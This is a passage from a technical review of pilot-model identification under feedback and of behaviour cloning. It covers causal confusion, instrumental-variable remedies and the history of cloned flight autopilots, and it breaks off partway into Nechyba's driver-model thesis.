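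Without an outside signal, the fit is perfect but contains no information about the pilot. Every error on the display then comes from an earlier stick movement, so anyone who knows how the aircraft responds can work backwards from the error to the movement that caused it, even if the pilot's eyes were closed.

### Too much freedom, and a signal from outside

Besides feedback, too much freedom in the model can make a fit misleading. Taylor and Balakrishnan pointed out that if nothing restricts the form of the pilot's law, the estimate accounts for the pilot's entire output and the remnant wrongly comes out as zero. Dividing the stick's frequency content by the error's gives one number for each frequency, and multiplying the error's frequency content by those numbers reproduces the stick recording exactly. This would work even if the stick recording came from a different flight than the error.

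A companion paper, *A Comparison of Human Response Modeling in the Time and Frequency Domains* (Taylor, 1967), shows such an estimate for a real pilot. The estimate jumped erratically from one frequency to the next, yet its coherence, a measure of how much of the output a linear law accounts for, was 1.0, the maximum. When Taylor smoothed the curve, the coherence fell to 0.91. Taylor concluded that any figure for the remnant has meaning only relative to a particular restricted model.

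Taylor and Balakrishnan preferred to restrict the model by limiting its memory. They let the stick depend on only about the last second of error, which left far fewer parameters than data points. This stops a model from fitting chance patterns in a single run, but it does not by itself remove the bias from feedback, which remains however long the run lasts.

An independent test signal removes that bias. The experimenter moves the target in a known way, multiplies the stick and the error each by the test signal, averages each product, and divides the stick average by the error average. The pilot's noise is independent of the test signal, so it averages out and the ratio approaches Yp. In the worked example, the ratio would be 4.

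Taylor nevertheless argued that the test signal made no difference to the bias. This is true for a single unsmoothed run, because the test signal appears in both the top and the bottom of the ratio and cancels. Frostell objected that the argument relied on a very poor estimate of the averages, which would make any two random signals appear related. Levison (1985), one of the creators of the optimal control model of the pilot, settled the matter in practice with a procedure that averages the products over many runs before dividing. If the remnant is large and the experimenter divides first, the result stays near the negative inverse of the aircraft no matter how many runs are averaged. Levison also warned against the common habit of discarding noisy measurements one at a time, which tends to keep the runs in which noise reinforced the pilot's response and so exaggerates the gain.

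### When an ordinary fit does recover the pilot

Routine flights contain no test signal, but a restriction on timing can take its place. Suppose that a deviation d changes at each time step by exactly the pilot's push a, and that the pilot pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with some noise:

d(t+1) = d(t) + a(t)

a(t) = −k·d(t) + n(t)

Nothing else disturbs the aircraft, so a fit that includes the next deviation finds a(t) = d(t+1) − d(t) with no error. This is the aircraft's equation rearranged. A fit that uses only the present deviation cannot produce this equation. If the noise at each step is independent of all earlier noise, then it is unrelated to d(t), and with enough data the fit returns −k, the pilot's true law, even though the pilot's noise is the only disturbance.

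Now suppose each random shock lasts for two steps, so that n(t) = u(t) + u(t−1), where the shocks u are independent and equally strong. The shock u(t−1) is still pushing the stick at time t, and it is also part of d(t) because it has already shifted the aircraft. The least-squares estimate becomes −k/2, so the estimated pilot corrects half as strongly as the real one. More data make the estimate more precise but do not remove this error.

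The bias in a causal fit, which uses only past and present errors, therefore depends on whether the noise stays correlated with itself for longer than the delay in the loop. A pilot who takes 0.2 seconds to respond cannot be reacting to anything more recent, so the model can ignore the last 0.2 seconds of error. If the noise's correlation has died away over that time, the errors that the model uses are uncorrelated with the current noise. If the correlation decays exponentially with a time constant τn, the part of the noise that remains predictable after a delay τ is e^(−τ/τn), which is 37 per cent when τ equals τn and about 2 per cent when τ is four times τn.

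*Measurement of Pilot Describing Functions from Flight Test Data* (Wingrove and Edwards, 1968) proposed this kind of correction, shifting the error signal by the pilot's delay before fitting, and illustrated it with the Gemini X space flight. *Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records* (Wingrove, 1971), from NASA's Ames Research Center, then tested how much it would help to restrict the model as well. It compared three methods, all of which used the time shift. The impulse-response method was the least restrictive, estimating 20 points of the pilot's response over time with almost no assumption about its shape. A second method built the response out of five standard filters. The parameter model was the most restrictive and used a particular equation with four adjustable numbers.

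Wingrove first tested the three methods on a simulated pilot whose control law was known. With a moderate outside disturbance, all three gave estimates close to that law. With no disturbance, and with the noise's correlation time and the pilot's delay both at 0.2 seconds, the estimates shifted towards the negative inverse of the aircraft's dynamics. The parameter model stayed closest to the true pilot, and the impulse-response method was furthest off. Shortening the correlation time or lengthening the delay reduced the error, as the theory predicted.

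The parameter model had the same form as the simulated pilot, an advantage that nobody can count on with people. Wingrove therefore suggested using the looser methods to check whether an assumed form is reasonable. In 12 minutes of tracking by a person controlling the pitch of a simulated jet transport, the three methods each left about 14.5 per cent of the output unexplained. Their estimates also agreed well with those from a test signal, apart from some scatter at low frequencies.

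The results were harder to judge for a formation-flying task, where the pilot's own noise was almost the only disturbance. The pilot watched both the roll angle and the sideways position of the aircraft, but because one determined the other, the two looser methods had no unique solution. The parameter model did have one, and it predicted that the aircraft would sway most at 0.5 and 1.75 radians per second. The records had peaks near both frequencies. Wingrove called the results reasonable, but this match is a weaker check than a test signal because the peaks came from the same records as the estimates.

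The best evidence that the bias can be small comes from Frostell, who applied the naive and the test-signal estimates to the same 207 runs. In these three-minute runs, six people tracked targets at three speeds with two simulated aircraft. The two estimates were very close at all frequencies in all six combinations of target speed and aircraft. These people behaved almost linearly and the target supplied a strong outside signal, so the pilot's law had most of the weight in the average. Frostell recommended the naive method, which took about a third less computing time, only when the noise is small.

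An ordinary fit is thus trustworthy when outside disturbances are strong compared with the pilot's noise. It can also work without them if the model includes the pilot's delay, the noise fades within that delay, and the model can represent the pilot's actual control law. When the noise lasts longer, the model also needs a correct description of the noise. If it learns how much of the noise carries over from one moment to the next, it can subtract the predictable part. The remaining noise at each step is then independent of earlier noise, as in the case where the fit returned −k.

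### A response that did not exist

Even with better software, analysts still have to make these choices. In *Constraints in Identification of Multi-Loop Feedforward Human Control Models*, Drop, Pool and colleagues (2016) tested whether modern methods could detect when a person was using feedforward as well as correcting errors through feedback. They simulated two human controllers, one using only feedback and one using both, so that they knew the correct answer. Each controller had to make an aircraft-like system follow smooth changes in pitch while a mixture of ten sine waves disturbed it. The researchers repeated the simulation with 50 different samples of human-like noise.

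They then fitted many models that predicted the stick's position from its past positions, the target and the error. The models differed in their number of terms and their delays. They scored each model on its accuracy on a later part of the run, with a penalty for every additional parameter, as in the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria.

The selected models explained about 98 per cent of the variation in the stick signal. Yet for the simulated person who used only feedback, the models chosen using either criterion still included a feedforward response. Its strength across frequencies resembled that of real feedforward but was lower, and its timing was reversed. An analyst who knew the true model could have spotted the reversal, but nobody knows the true model of a real person. Checking the models on a later part of the run did not prevent the mistake, presumably because that part came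 from the same feedback loop.

Raising the penalty for complexity removed the false feedforward, but a much higher penalty caused the opposite mistake. When the simulated person did use feedforward, models without it scored better because they were simpler and fitted nearly as well. Their feedback response slowly added up the error, which happened to produce similar stick movements on these targets.

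Drop and colleagues also compared a direct fit, which ignores the feedback loop, with a two-stage method designed for closed loops. The two-stage method first estimates what the error would have been without the pilot's noise, then uses that estimate to model the pilot. Contrary to their expectation, the direct fit was on average more accurate below about 7 radians per second, the range that matters most for this task, and was less likely to indicate feedforward where there was none. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that the direct fit included past stick positions, which gave it a rough model of the noise, while the two-stage method carried errors from its first stage into the second. They proposed setting the penalty with simulations that resemble the expected human behaviour, and showing how the result changes with the penalty.

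### Clones that repeat the last action

A pilot modeller wants to know the pilot's control law. Someone who trains a clone may care only about what the clone does, but a clone that has learned the wrong relationship will act on it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When the clone drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only if it brakes. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians, and drives better. De Haan and colleagues use the term "causal confusion" for relying on a signal that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

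The expert's previous action is the most common such signal. If a program records a driver ten times a second, and the driver switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds, repeating the previous action gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time. The other 2 per cent are the moments when the driver decided to start or stop braking. A clone that copies the previous action never makes those decisions, so it cannot get a stopped car moving again.

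De Haan and colleagues tested this effect by adding the previous action to the observations in five standard tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In the games, they displayed a symbol for the action in a corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action scored lower even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

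De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in driving experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it (0.83 against 0.99) but drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269, and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, but this difference is less certain because the results varied widely.

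The pilot equations suggest why a history of observations can be as risky as a printed symbol. In the example with the deviation d, the law a(t) = d(t+1) − d(t) fits perfectly but requires the next deviation, which a clone does not have when it must act. If the clone instead uses the latest change it can see, d(t) − d(t−1), which equals its previous push, it makes the same push again. An aircraft that had begun to drift would keep drifting. The negative inverse of the aircraft, applied one step late, therefore repeats the last action. This connection is an inference from the equations. De Haan and colleagues trace behaviour cloning back to Widrow and Smith's 1964 work but do not discuss the pilot modellers' problem.

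Using past actions as inputs can help in pilot modelling but do harm in imitation learning. Drop and colleagues used past stick positions to account for noise, but judged each model by running it on the target and error alone, so a model that only repeated the last recorded stick position would have scored badly. A clone tested one step at a time, with the expert's real previous action as an input, can score well just by copying that action.

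De Haan and colleagues propose finding the right inputs by experiment. They train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Then they either run it with different subsets and record the total score, or ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. For the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Expert queries also helped in both tasks. DAgger, a method that repeatedly asks the expert to label the situations a clone reaches, needed hundreds of queries for the car and tens of thousands for the robot to earn similar rewards.

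De Haan and colleagues tested the method only on tasks to which they had added the misleading signal. Expert queries did not help in the Atari games. The method also assumes that each input describes a separate feature of the situation, and it did worse when they mixed the inputs.

Later methods need less experimentation. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on the clone's tendency to repeat the previous action, which it calls the copycat problem. Because the misleading signal is known in advance, the method can work from recordings alone, in tasks where the clone needs a history. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary each demonstration's starting situation and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions,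 the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a jointed arm.

Like the pilot modellers' test signal, varying the start adds variation that the expert's own behaviour did not produce. This comparison is also an inference.

### Noise that lasts longer than one step

In the brake-light example, the clone had access to everything the driver used but relied on something else. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study a harder case, in which something unrecorded pushes the expert's actions for several steps. In their example, a quadcopter pilot tries to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind has already carried the aircraft to the left and is still turning it left, so the recordings seem to show that a pilot who has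 drifted left should turn further left.

Their basic model has the same two-step noise as the example in which the fit returned −k/2. If a clone with that halved correction flies in the same noise, its deviations have twice the variance of the expert's, so they are typically about 1.4 times as large. The clone corrects in the right direction but too weakly, and more recordings from the same expert will not change that.

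Swamy and colleagues borrow their remedy from economics. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a quantity that affects the input but has no connection with the noise. They use an earlier state of the system. In the example, the deviation d(t−1) influences d(t), but it came before the shock u(t−1) that contaminates both d(t) and the push a(t). The instrumental estimate is

average of d(t−1)·a(t) ÷ average of d(t−1)·d(t) = −k

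which is the expert's true law. Levison's ratio for pilots has the same form, with the test signal as the instrument. Looking further back when noise lasts longer also resembles Wingrove's time shift. Swamy and colleagues cite economists and earlier work on learning dynamical systems, but none of the pilot studies, so both parallels are inferences.

Two methods, DoubIL and ResiduIL, apply the idea to more complicated policies. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone and uses it in a simulator to produce a new version of each next state, with fresh noise. It then trains a second clone to predict the recorded actions from these new states. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains one network to choose actions and a second to predict the first network's errors from the earlier state, and training continues until the second network can no longer predict them.

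In simulations of a lunar lander, a running two-legged robot and a four-legged robot, both methods recovered the expert's intended actions better than behaviour cloning. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert's performance on the two robots. The experts were trained programs, and Swamy and colleagues added noise of the kind their theory assumes, so the results are good evidence for the mathematics but little evidence of how often human demonstrations contain such noise. The methods also work less well the longer the noise persists, because the instrument must then come from further back in time and contains less information about the present state.

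The difference between an ordinary clone and an instrumental one estimates the average hidden push in each situation, so a large difference suggests that the recordings contain lasting noise. Frostell's comparison of naive and test-signal estimates can provide the same check for pilots.

### The dispute over causes

Swamy and colleagues also report an objection to the term causal confusion. Jonathan Spencer and colleagues argued in 2021 that the examples of de Haan and colleagues contain no hidden common cause, because the clone observes everything that influenced the expert. On this view, the clones fail because of distribution shift, since the brake light and the pedestrian almost always occur together in the demonstrations but not when the clone drives.

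The objection is correct about the examples, though the failures that de Haan and colleagues measured are still real. It also matters for the choice of remedy. If the clone can observe all the causes, demonstrations in which the misleading signal and the true cause disagree can correct it. But if lasting noise is hidden from the clone, it will learn the same wrong law from more demonstrations from the same source.

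Work from 2026 treats the problem as open under either name. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups the copying of past actions with newer failures in robots, such as policies that follow the camera's viewpoint and ignore their written instructions. It notes that each failure has needed its own fix, that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another failure, and that the general remedy of questioning the expert during operation is expensive. It also describes a case where the network's input already contains part of the action to be learned. Copying is then the exact solution to the training problem, one that "no amount of data removes." This claim is stronger than saying that clones copy when they have too few examples, and it agrees with the pilot modellers' result that, in a loop with no outside signal, a perfect fit recovers only the aircraft.

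## Autopilots learned from three people flying a simulated Cessna

Balancing a pole takes one kind of correction throughout, but flying takes different kinds for the take-off, the turns and the landing. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie cloned people who flew a complete circuit in a simulated Cessna. The autopilots could fly the circuit and land, and they approached the runway more smoothly than the human trainer. But they coped badly with changed conditions, and researchers in Australia, Slovenia and Portugal spent more than a decade trying to find out what they lacked.

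### The recordings and the decision trees

Three people each flew the same route 30 times, using a mouse as the stick and keys for the throttle and flaps. The route had seven stages. The pilot took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left until the aircraft was heading back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. The simulator wrote a record whenever the pilot changed a control, up to 1,000 times in a flight, which gave about 90,000 records. Each record contained 20 variables, including the aircraft's position, speed, angles and control settings.

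C4.5, a general-purpose learning program, then built decision trees from the records. Each stage had four trees, one each for the elevator (which pitches the nose up or down), the ailerons (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps, so a clone of one pilot had 28 trees. Handwritten code detected the end of each stage and switched to the next stage's trees.

In their later account of the experiment, Bain and Sammut give one pilot's elevator tree for take-off. If the aircraft is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees up, the tree pulls the stick back firmly. Otherwise it leaves the stick level. The left turn needs two controls at once. In a simplified version, the aileron tree banks the aircraft until the wings reach a set angle, while the elevator tree pulls the nose up harder as the bank steepens. Neither tree refers to the other, but they produce a coordinated turn because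 the bank the ailerons cause is an input to the elevator tree.

Sammut and colleagues made a separate clone of each pilot because the pilots' styles conflicted. To correct a small loss of altitude, one pilot might add thrust, since a faster aircraft gets more lift, and leave the elevator alone, while another might adjust the elevator and leave the throttle alone. Decision trees trained on both pilots could end up making both corrections or neither, because C4.5 learned each control separately.

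The records also needed a lot of cleaning. Pushing the stick out and letting it return produced intermediate values that the pilot had not aimed for, so a filter kept only the steady points and the extremes of each movement. C4.5 could only choose among categories, so another program divided each control's range into bands to suit each pilot. C4.5 did not account for the order of the bands, so it treated a slightly wrong stick position as no better than a completely wrong one.

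### Putting the pilot's delay back

Pilots act on what they saw a moment earlier, so Sammut and colleagues paired each action with the state of the aircraft one to three seconds before it. The delay was a guess, because nobody could know which moment the pilot had responded to, and pilots often prepare a response before they need it. When the clone flew, a queue delayed each decision by the same amount before it reached the controls. A second queue averaged the most recent decisions so that the stick moved gradually.

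The take-off tree shows why the delay had to be restored. The tree stops pulling once the nose is 4 degrees up, but the aircraft keeps pitching up because earlier commands are still in the queue. The nose usually ends at about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's own result. Without the queue, the same tree would have stopped it much nearer to 4 degrees.

These lags are much longer than the 0.07 to 0.43 seconds that McRuer and Krendel measured in tracking tasks. In the crossover model, a loop is stable only up to a crossover frequency of about 1.6 radians per second with a one-second delay, and about 0.5 with a three-second delay. These limits are only a rough guide, because the trees switch between fixed actions instead of responding in proportion to an error. They suggest that such a clone can correct slow deviations but not fast ones. That was good enough for a circuit in calm air, but the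 clone could not have controlled McRuer and Krendel's unstable aircraft, where even a half-second delay was too long.

### A complete flight, flown more smoothly

The clone took off, flew the circuit and landed, but it had trouble levelling out after the climb and only slowed its ascent. To level out, a pilot has to hold the stick forward for long enough. The rules lacked this timing because none of the 20 variables measured how long a control had been in its position.

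On the approach to the runway, the clone flew more smoothly than the pilot it learned from. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had noticed this "clean-up effect" in pole balancing in 1990. The pilot's records contained slips, inconsistent choices and corrections for lapses of attention. C4.5 removed much of this by pruning, which cuts off branches of the decision tree that are based on too little evidence.

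Pruning can make a clone better than its teacher. Suppose that in a group of similar situations the pilot has two choices, picks the right one 70 per cent of the time, and errs independently each time. The clone always takes the majority choice among the recorded examples at the end of a branch. If a finely divided tree leaves five examples at the end of each branch, the majority is wrong in about 16 per cent of branches. If pruning raises the number to 25, the majority is wrong in less than 2 per cent, compared with the pilot's error rate of 30 per cent.

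Sammut and colleagues started with large trees and pruned them harder and harder until a tree could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest one that still could. Testing on recorded data might have favored a different tree, because trees would have scored higher for predicting the pilot's habits, whether or not those habits helped control the aircraft. But the flight tests covered only the standard route.

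Pruning cannot distinguish a slip from a rare but necessary correction. If three records of a pilot recovering from a dangerously steep bank fall among hundreds of ordinary ones, they look like noise. Pruning can therefore make the clone fly smoothly on a normal flight but also remove the corrections it would need when something goes wrong.

### Full thrust because the aircraft is fast

One of the thrust rules reversed cause and effect by setting full thrust when airspeed was high. The two occurred together in the recordings because the pilots opened the throttle and the aircraft then gained speed. But an aircraft waiting on the runway has no airspeed, so a clone that relied on this rule alone would never have started moving.

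This is the same kind of mistake as braking because the brake light is on. De Haan and colleagues named it causal confusion years later. Pairing each action with an earlier state did not prevent it, because pilots keep the throttle open for much longer than three seconds once they have opened it, so the airspeed was often already high in the earlier state too.

Sammut and colleagues removed the rule by pruning more heavily. They raised C4.5's setting for the minimum number of examples in a split from 5 to 500. For comparison, Bain and Sammut count 1,804 examples in the 30 take-offs used for the traditional clone, so a tree with that setting has room for only a few branches. There were presumably too few examples with less than full thrust to keep a separate branch, so the tree would set full thrust at any airspeed.

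Pruning worked because the correct rule was simpler than the false one. It removes rules that few examples support, but it cannot check whether a rule mistakes an effect for a cause, so a rule with that error would survive if thousands of examples supported it.

### Why good pilots are bad teachers

Sammut and colleagues remarked that "good pilots are bad" for training an autopilot. Like a driver who never leaves the lane, a pilot who rarely touches the controls seldom shows what to do when something goes wrong. Such pilots also produced fewer records, because the researchers recorded data only when a control changed.

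A clumsy pilot also gives poor demonstrations unless the recoveries are good. The best demonstrations for a clone would come from someone who often strays from the route and returns to it consistently, so that pruning removes the straying and keeps the return. Bain and Sammut report that training with disturbances makes clones more robust, though only to some extent, and later theory made precise how spreading demonstrations over more situations helps.

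In 1997, G. M. Shiraz and Sammut found another source of recoveries with a system called Parvaz. The autopilot flew the aircraft while a human trainer watched. When the autopilot strayed, the trainer could pause the flight and write a new rule, or take over and demonstrate the right actions. The trainer's corrections began from the autopilot's mistakes, much as in the later method DAgger. According to Bain and Sammut, Shiraz's subjects could write rules for most of the flight, but some found it easier to demonstrate the difficult parts. The landing was especially hard to put into words. All the subjects, including people who had never used a flight simulator, ended up with a working autopilot.

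### A faster aircraft and incremental corrections

Rui Camacho, then at the Turing Institute, repeated the experiment with a simulated F-16 fighter. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) describes an autopilot made of 72 learned behaviours. Michie and Camacho compare each set of behaviours to a committee of specialists for the rudder, elevators, thrust and so on, chaired by a flight plan that only recognises when each stage begins. The clean-up effect appeared again, and the autopilot controlled the F-16 more tightly than the human had.

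Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, report that the controllers from both the Cessna and the F-16 experiments lacked robustness, so tight control on the practised flight had been poor evidence about any other flight. They trace the weakness to the form of the rules. The early trees assigned a control position to each range of situations, as if the pilot had memorised a stick position for every circumstance. Camacho and Brazdil thought it more plausible that people leave the controls alone while things are going well. When something drifts from its target, they make a rough correction, wait for the effect, and correct again. In their incremental correction model, the clone therefore learns changes to the controls instead of positions:

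change in control = 0, if the situation is acceptable

change in control = f(state, goals, other controls), if it is not

One tree determines whether to act, and another determines the size of the change. The clone can now add up corrections over time. If an unfamiliar load keeps the nose too low, a memorised stick position may leave it there indefinitely, but repeated changes can continue until the error is gone. McRuer and Krendel's tracker did something similar with the aircraft whose angle followed the stick directly.

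Camacho flew 90 level left turns in the simulated F-16 by instruments alone, with randomly chosen targets, and the computer recorded about 481,000 samples, ten per second. The new design made an old problem obvious, because samples in which a control stayed still outnumbered the others by 36 to 1. A program that never moved the control would have been right about 97 per cent of the time. Camacho and Brazdil therefore trained the first tree on equal numbers of samples with and without a control change.

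The C4.5 clone flew all 90 turns without crashing. Its training data came from half of those turns. The table shows the average deviation from the target on the other half for Camacho, the C4.5 clone and a clone built with CART, a program that can predict numbers as well as categories and test several variables at once.

| Who flew | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
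|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| C4.5 clone | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| CART clone | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

Both clones held the climb rate and bank angle more steadily than Camacho had, which clearly shows the clean-up effect. The C4.5 clone held its altitude less well, however, so the effect is not automatic. The test was also narrower than the early circuit, covering only one manoeuvre and one pilot, who was also a designer of the clone.

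### Clones that succeed by different means

A successful clone may have learned something other than its operator's strategy. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes an experiment in which eight students learned to control a simulated pole and cart without knowing what they were controlling. They saw only four moving bars, showing the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. They could push left or right with a fixed force, and the simulation ran at an eighth of normal speed.

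Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write down their skill as a computer program. After about a week, they had written many versions, typically around 30 lines long, but none could complete the task. They reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They also lacked a kind of information they had used in manual control, which was how long a quantity had been moving in the same direction. The early flight clone had lacked the same sort of information when leveling out.

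One of the two, Andrej Zalar, then gave a learning program two recordings of his performance. By this time he knew what the system was and could watch an animation of it. He made the recordings specifically to teach the program, starting one from each end of the track. After adjusting the pruning, he obtained several successful controllers.

The clones did not control the cart as Zalar did. He kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while the clone that Bratko examined changed direction at almost every step, about five times as often. Its movements looked more like those of a standard textbook controller. Bratko concluded that the clone gave little insight into Zalar's skill, even though it worked well. The experiment also complicates the clean-up effect, because this clone replaced Zalar's style instead of tidying it up. In his review of the field, Bratko says only that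 clones had "occasionally" outperformed the people they copied.

Bratko obtained a more recognisable description by reducing the recordings to signs, such as whether the pole leaned left or right and which way it was turning, and adding the previous push. According to the new tree, Zalar kept pushing left while the pole rotated left and for part of its way back towards upright, so the pole rocked from side to side. An operator could move the cart along the track by reversing the push slightly earlier on one side than on the other, which made the rocking uneven. Pruning had removed the cart's position from the tree because its influence was too irregular, although the purpose of the task was to bring the cart to the middle.

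Tanja Urbancic and Bratko met a similar difficulty when they cloned people operating a simulated harbour crane, which moves a load that swings on a rope. Asked for instructions that a novice or a program could follow, one operator advised changing the force a little before the next minimum of an oscillation. Bratko reports that every attempt to turn such instructions directly into a controller failed. The instructions did show that the operators attended more to the recent course of a swing than to any exact reading. Clones built as regression trees, which give a number or a formula at the end of each branch, could operate the crane, but like the flight clones, they were not reliably robust when the task changed.

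### Putting the goals back

Bain and Sammut blamed the clones' brittleness partly on their lack of goals. In the original flight clones, the only goals were in the handwritten code that switched between stages.

There was already some evidence that goals helped. Researchers at the University of Michigan had built a flight model largely by hand, and Michie attributes its success under varied starting conditions to its goal-directed design. David Stirling's CHURPS method began with an expert's scores, between 0 and 1, for how strongly each control influenced each goal. A program used these scores to work out which control to use for each goal, even if some controls had failed, and an ordinary feedback controller then operated the controls. Bain and Sammut found that CHURPS flew more smoothly and robustly than the clones, but it needed much more help from the expert. For example, the instruction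 to turn left until the aircraft was heading back became a list of targets for bank, pitch, airspeed and climb rate, each with a tolerance. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from having goals and how much from the expert who supplied them.

Bain and Sammut tried to learn the goals from recordings too. Their method, GRAIL, learns one set of rules that predicts how the aircraft responds to the controls and another that gives the pilot's inferred goals. In one example, the goal rules set a target pitch of 10 degrees for most of the climb, 4 degrees from about 1,920 feet and 2 degrees at about 2,000 feet. If the nose is a tenth of a degree below its target, the controller finds a rule that predicts a rise of about that much and uses that rule's elevator setting, which is −0.19 in this case.

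GRAIL needed only one recorded take-off, where the older method had used 30, and its take-off program had 65 lines instead of 221. For landing, the older clone's rules filled 8,542 lines of code, more than the 8,428 examples they came from, though converting the trees to code inflated the count somewhat. GRAIL's landing program had 680 lines and was learned from five recordings. It approached the runway reasonably well but did not yet land as well as the older clone. Bain and Sammut had reasons to hope it would be more robust, but they had not shown that it was.

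Suc and Bratko (1997), in *Skill Reconstruction as Induction of LQ Controllers with Subgoals*, recovered goals from crane operators with the help of control theory. A linear-quadratic, or LQ, controller is the best controller for a system that responds linearly when the cost is the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. Kleinman, Baron and Levison's model of the pilot uses the same kind of cost. For a single measured quantity x and a goal g, the controller's output is

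u = −k·(x − g)

where k depends on the system's response and on the relative cost of errors and effort. Rearranging the equation gives the goal that would explain an observed action:

g = x + u/k

Suppose a trolley is at 10 metres, k is 2 and the operator applies a force of 8 units. The operator is acting as if the goal were 14 metres. If later actions imply a goal of 30 metres, the operator has probably moved to another subgoal. A real crane has several interacting quantities, so the calculation is harder, but the principle is similar. The learning program first builds an approximate model of the crane from the recordings, then uses it to find the subgoals that the operator seems to pursue at each stage.

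According to Camacho and Brazdil, the LQ clones handled the swing of the rope without difficulty and did better than Urbancic and Bratko's regression trees. The method also found the stages of the task automatically, whereas the flight experiments had relied on handwritten code for this. Urbancic (2001) called the introduction of goals and subgoals an essential improvement on earlier work, including her own. However, part of the LQ clones' robustness comes from control theory, which supplies corrections for situations the operator never met. The method also infers subgoals by assuming that the operator behaves like an LQ controller, but a person may have had other reasons for the same movements.

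### Turbulence and an unfamiliar route

Andrew Isaac and Sammut returned to flight with goal-directed clones in 2003, in *Goal-directed Learning to Fly*. Their system learned the pilot's target settings for a manoeuvre separately from the control actions that reach them. They tested the clones in turbulence. Gusts push the aircraft into states the pilot did not choose, so turbulence tests whether a clone can both repeat a route and return to its target.

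A year later, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, Suc, Bratko and Sammut dropped direct copying of stick movements altogether. Three pilots flew a simulated PC-9, a two-seat training aircraft, around a circuit with four left turns. Eight square windows in the sky, each 200 feet wide, marked the route. A clone completed the task if it passed through all eight and landed. It partially completed the task if it passed through at least five, missed the others by less than 100 feet and landed.

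A learning program extracted only the direction of the pilots' responses from the recordings. In the simplest pair of rules, the aircraft banks further left the further left the next window is, and pitches further up the higher the window is. These rules do not specify how far to bank or pitch, so Suc and colleagues randomly generated 50 sets of curves to use as controllers. Each set satisfied a slightly more elaborate pair of rules and a few common-sense limits, such as no bank when the window is straight ahead. Of the 50 controllers, 27 flew the circuit completely or partially. The other 23 failed, although they also turned towards the window.

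Suc and colleagues then took ten clones that had completed the circuit and tested them in new conditions. In turbulence, all ten completed it at least partially. On a new route, with a climbing right turn and a sharper left turn than any in the recordings, eight of the ten did. The recordings contained no turbulence or right turns. Because the researchers chose ten clones that already worked, the results are better evidence of what the best clones can do than of how reliable the method is.

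One of their controllers is simple enough to work through by hand. It aims for a bank of

target bank = −1.8 × (angle to the next window)

where angles to the left are positive for the window and negative for the bank. To find the stick movement, it uses a model of the aircraft that the learning program fitted to three flights:

bank in one second = 0.994 × bank − 0.003 × airspeed + 2.773 × stick + 0.155

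If the window is 2 degrees to the left, the target bank is −3.6 degrees. With the wings level and an airspeed of 90, the equation gives a stick position of about −1.3. If a gust has just tipped the aircraft 5 degrees to the right, the target stays the same, but the stick position becomes about −3.0. The controller calculates that correction from the target and the aircraft's response, so no pilot had to demonstrate it. A clone that learned stick positions directly would have needed a similar gust in its recordings.

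The controller also completed the new route and handled turbulence. It still flew well when Suc and colleagues changed the multiplier from −1.8 to −3 and changed the pitch multipliers too, so the exact strength of the pilot's corrections mattered little in this aircraft.

Much of the success came from the designers, who chose the target quantities, provided the angle to the next window as an input, and added the common-sense limits. The rule for airspeed still depended on the original route. For banking, the clone learned from the pilots to turn towards its destination, a rule an engineer could have written without recording anyone.

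## Driver models that predicted well and left the road

The researchers who cloned pilots judged their autopilots by letting them fly. A clone's prediction error on recorded data is much easier to measure, but it can be misleading, as Michael Nechyba showed in *Learning and Validation of Human Control Strategies* (1998), his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. He cloned people driving a simulated car. Two training methods produced clones with about the same prediction error, but the clones drove very differently, and one left the road in under five seconds.

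### Six drivers on winding roads

Nechyba used a simulator so that people could drive at the limit of their ability without endangering anyone. His drivers were six men in their mid-twenties, whom he names after film comedians. They steered with a mouse and used its buttons for the gas and brake. After up to 15 minutes of practice, each drove three different 20-kilometre roads as fast as he could without leaving them. The roads were 10 metres wide, with curves of 100 to 200 metres in radius, and drivers could see only the next 100 metres. Average speeds ranged from 52 to 75 miles per hour, so most runs lasted ten minutes or slightly longer.

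The computer recorded data 50 times a second during each run, and each clone learned from a single run. The clone predicted the next steering angle and pedal force from the car's recent speeds and turning rate, the driver's last few steering and pedal commands, and ten points along the road ahead. Nechyba shuffled the records, trained the clone on half of them (about 15,000) and measured its prediction error on the other half. He used a fourth 20-kilometre road to choose how much history to give the clones, and a fifth to test their driving.

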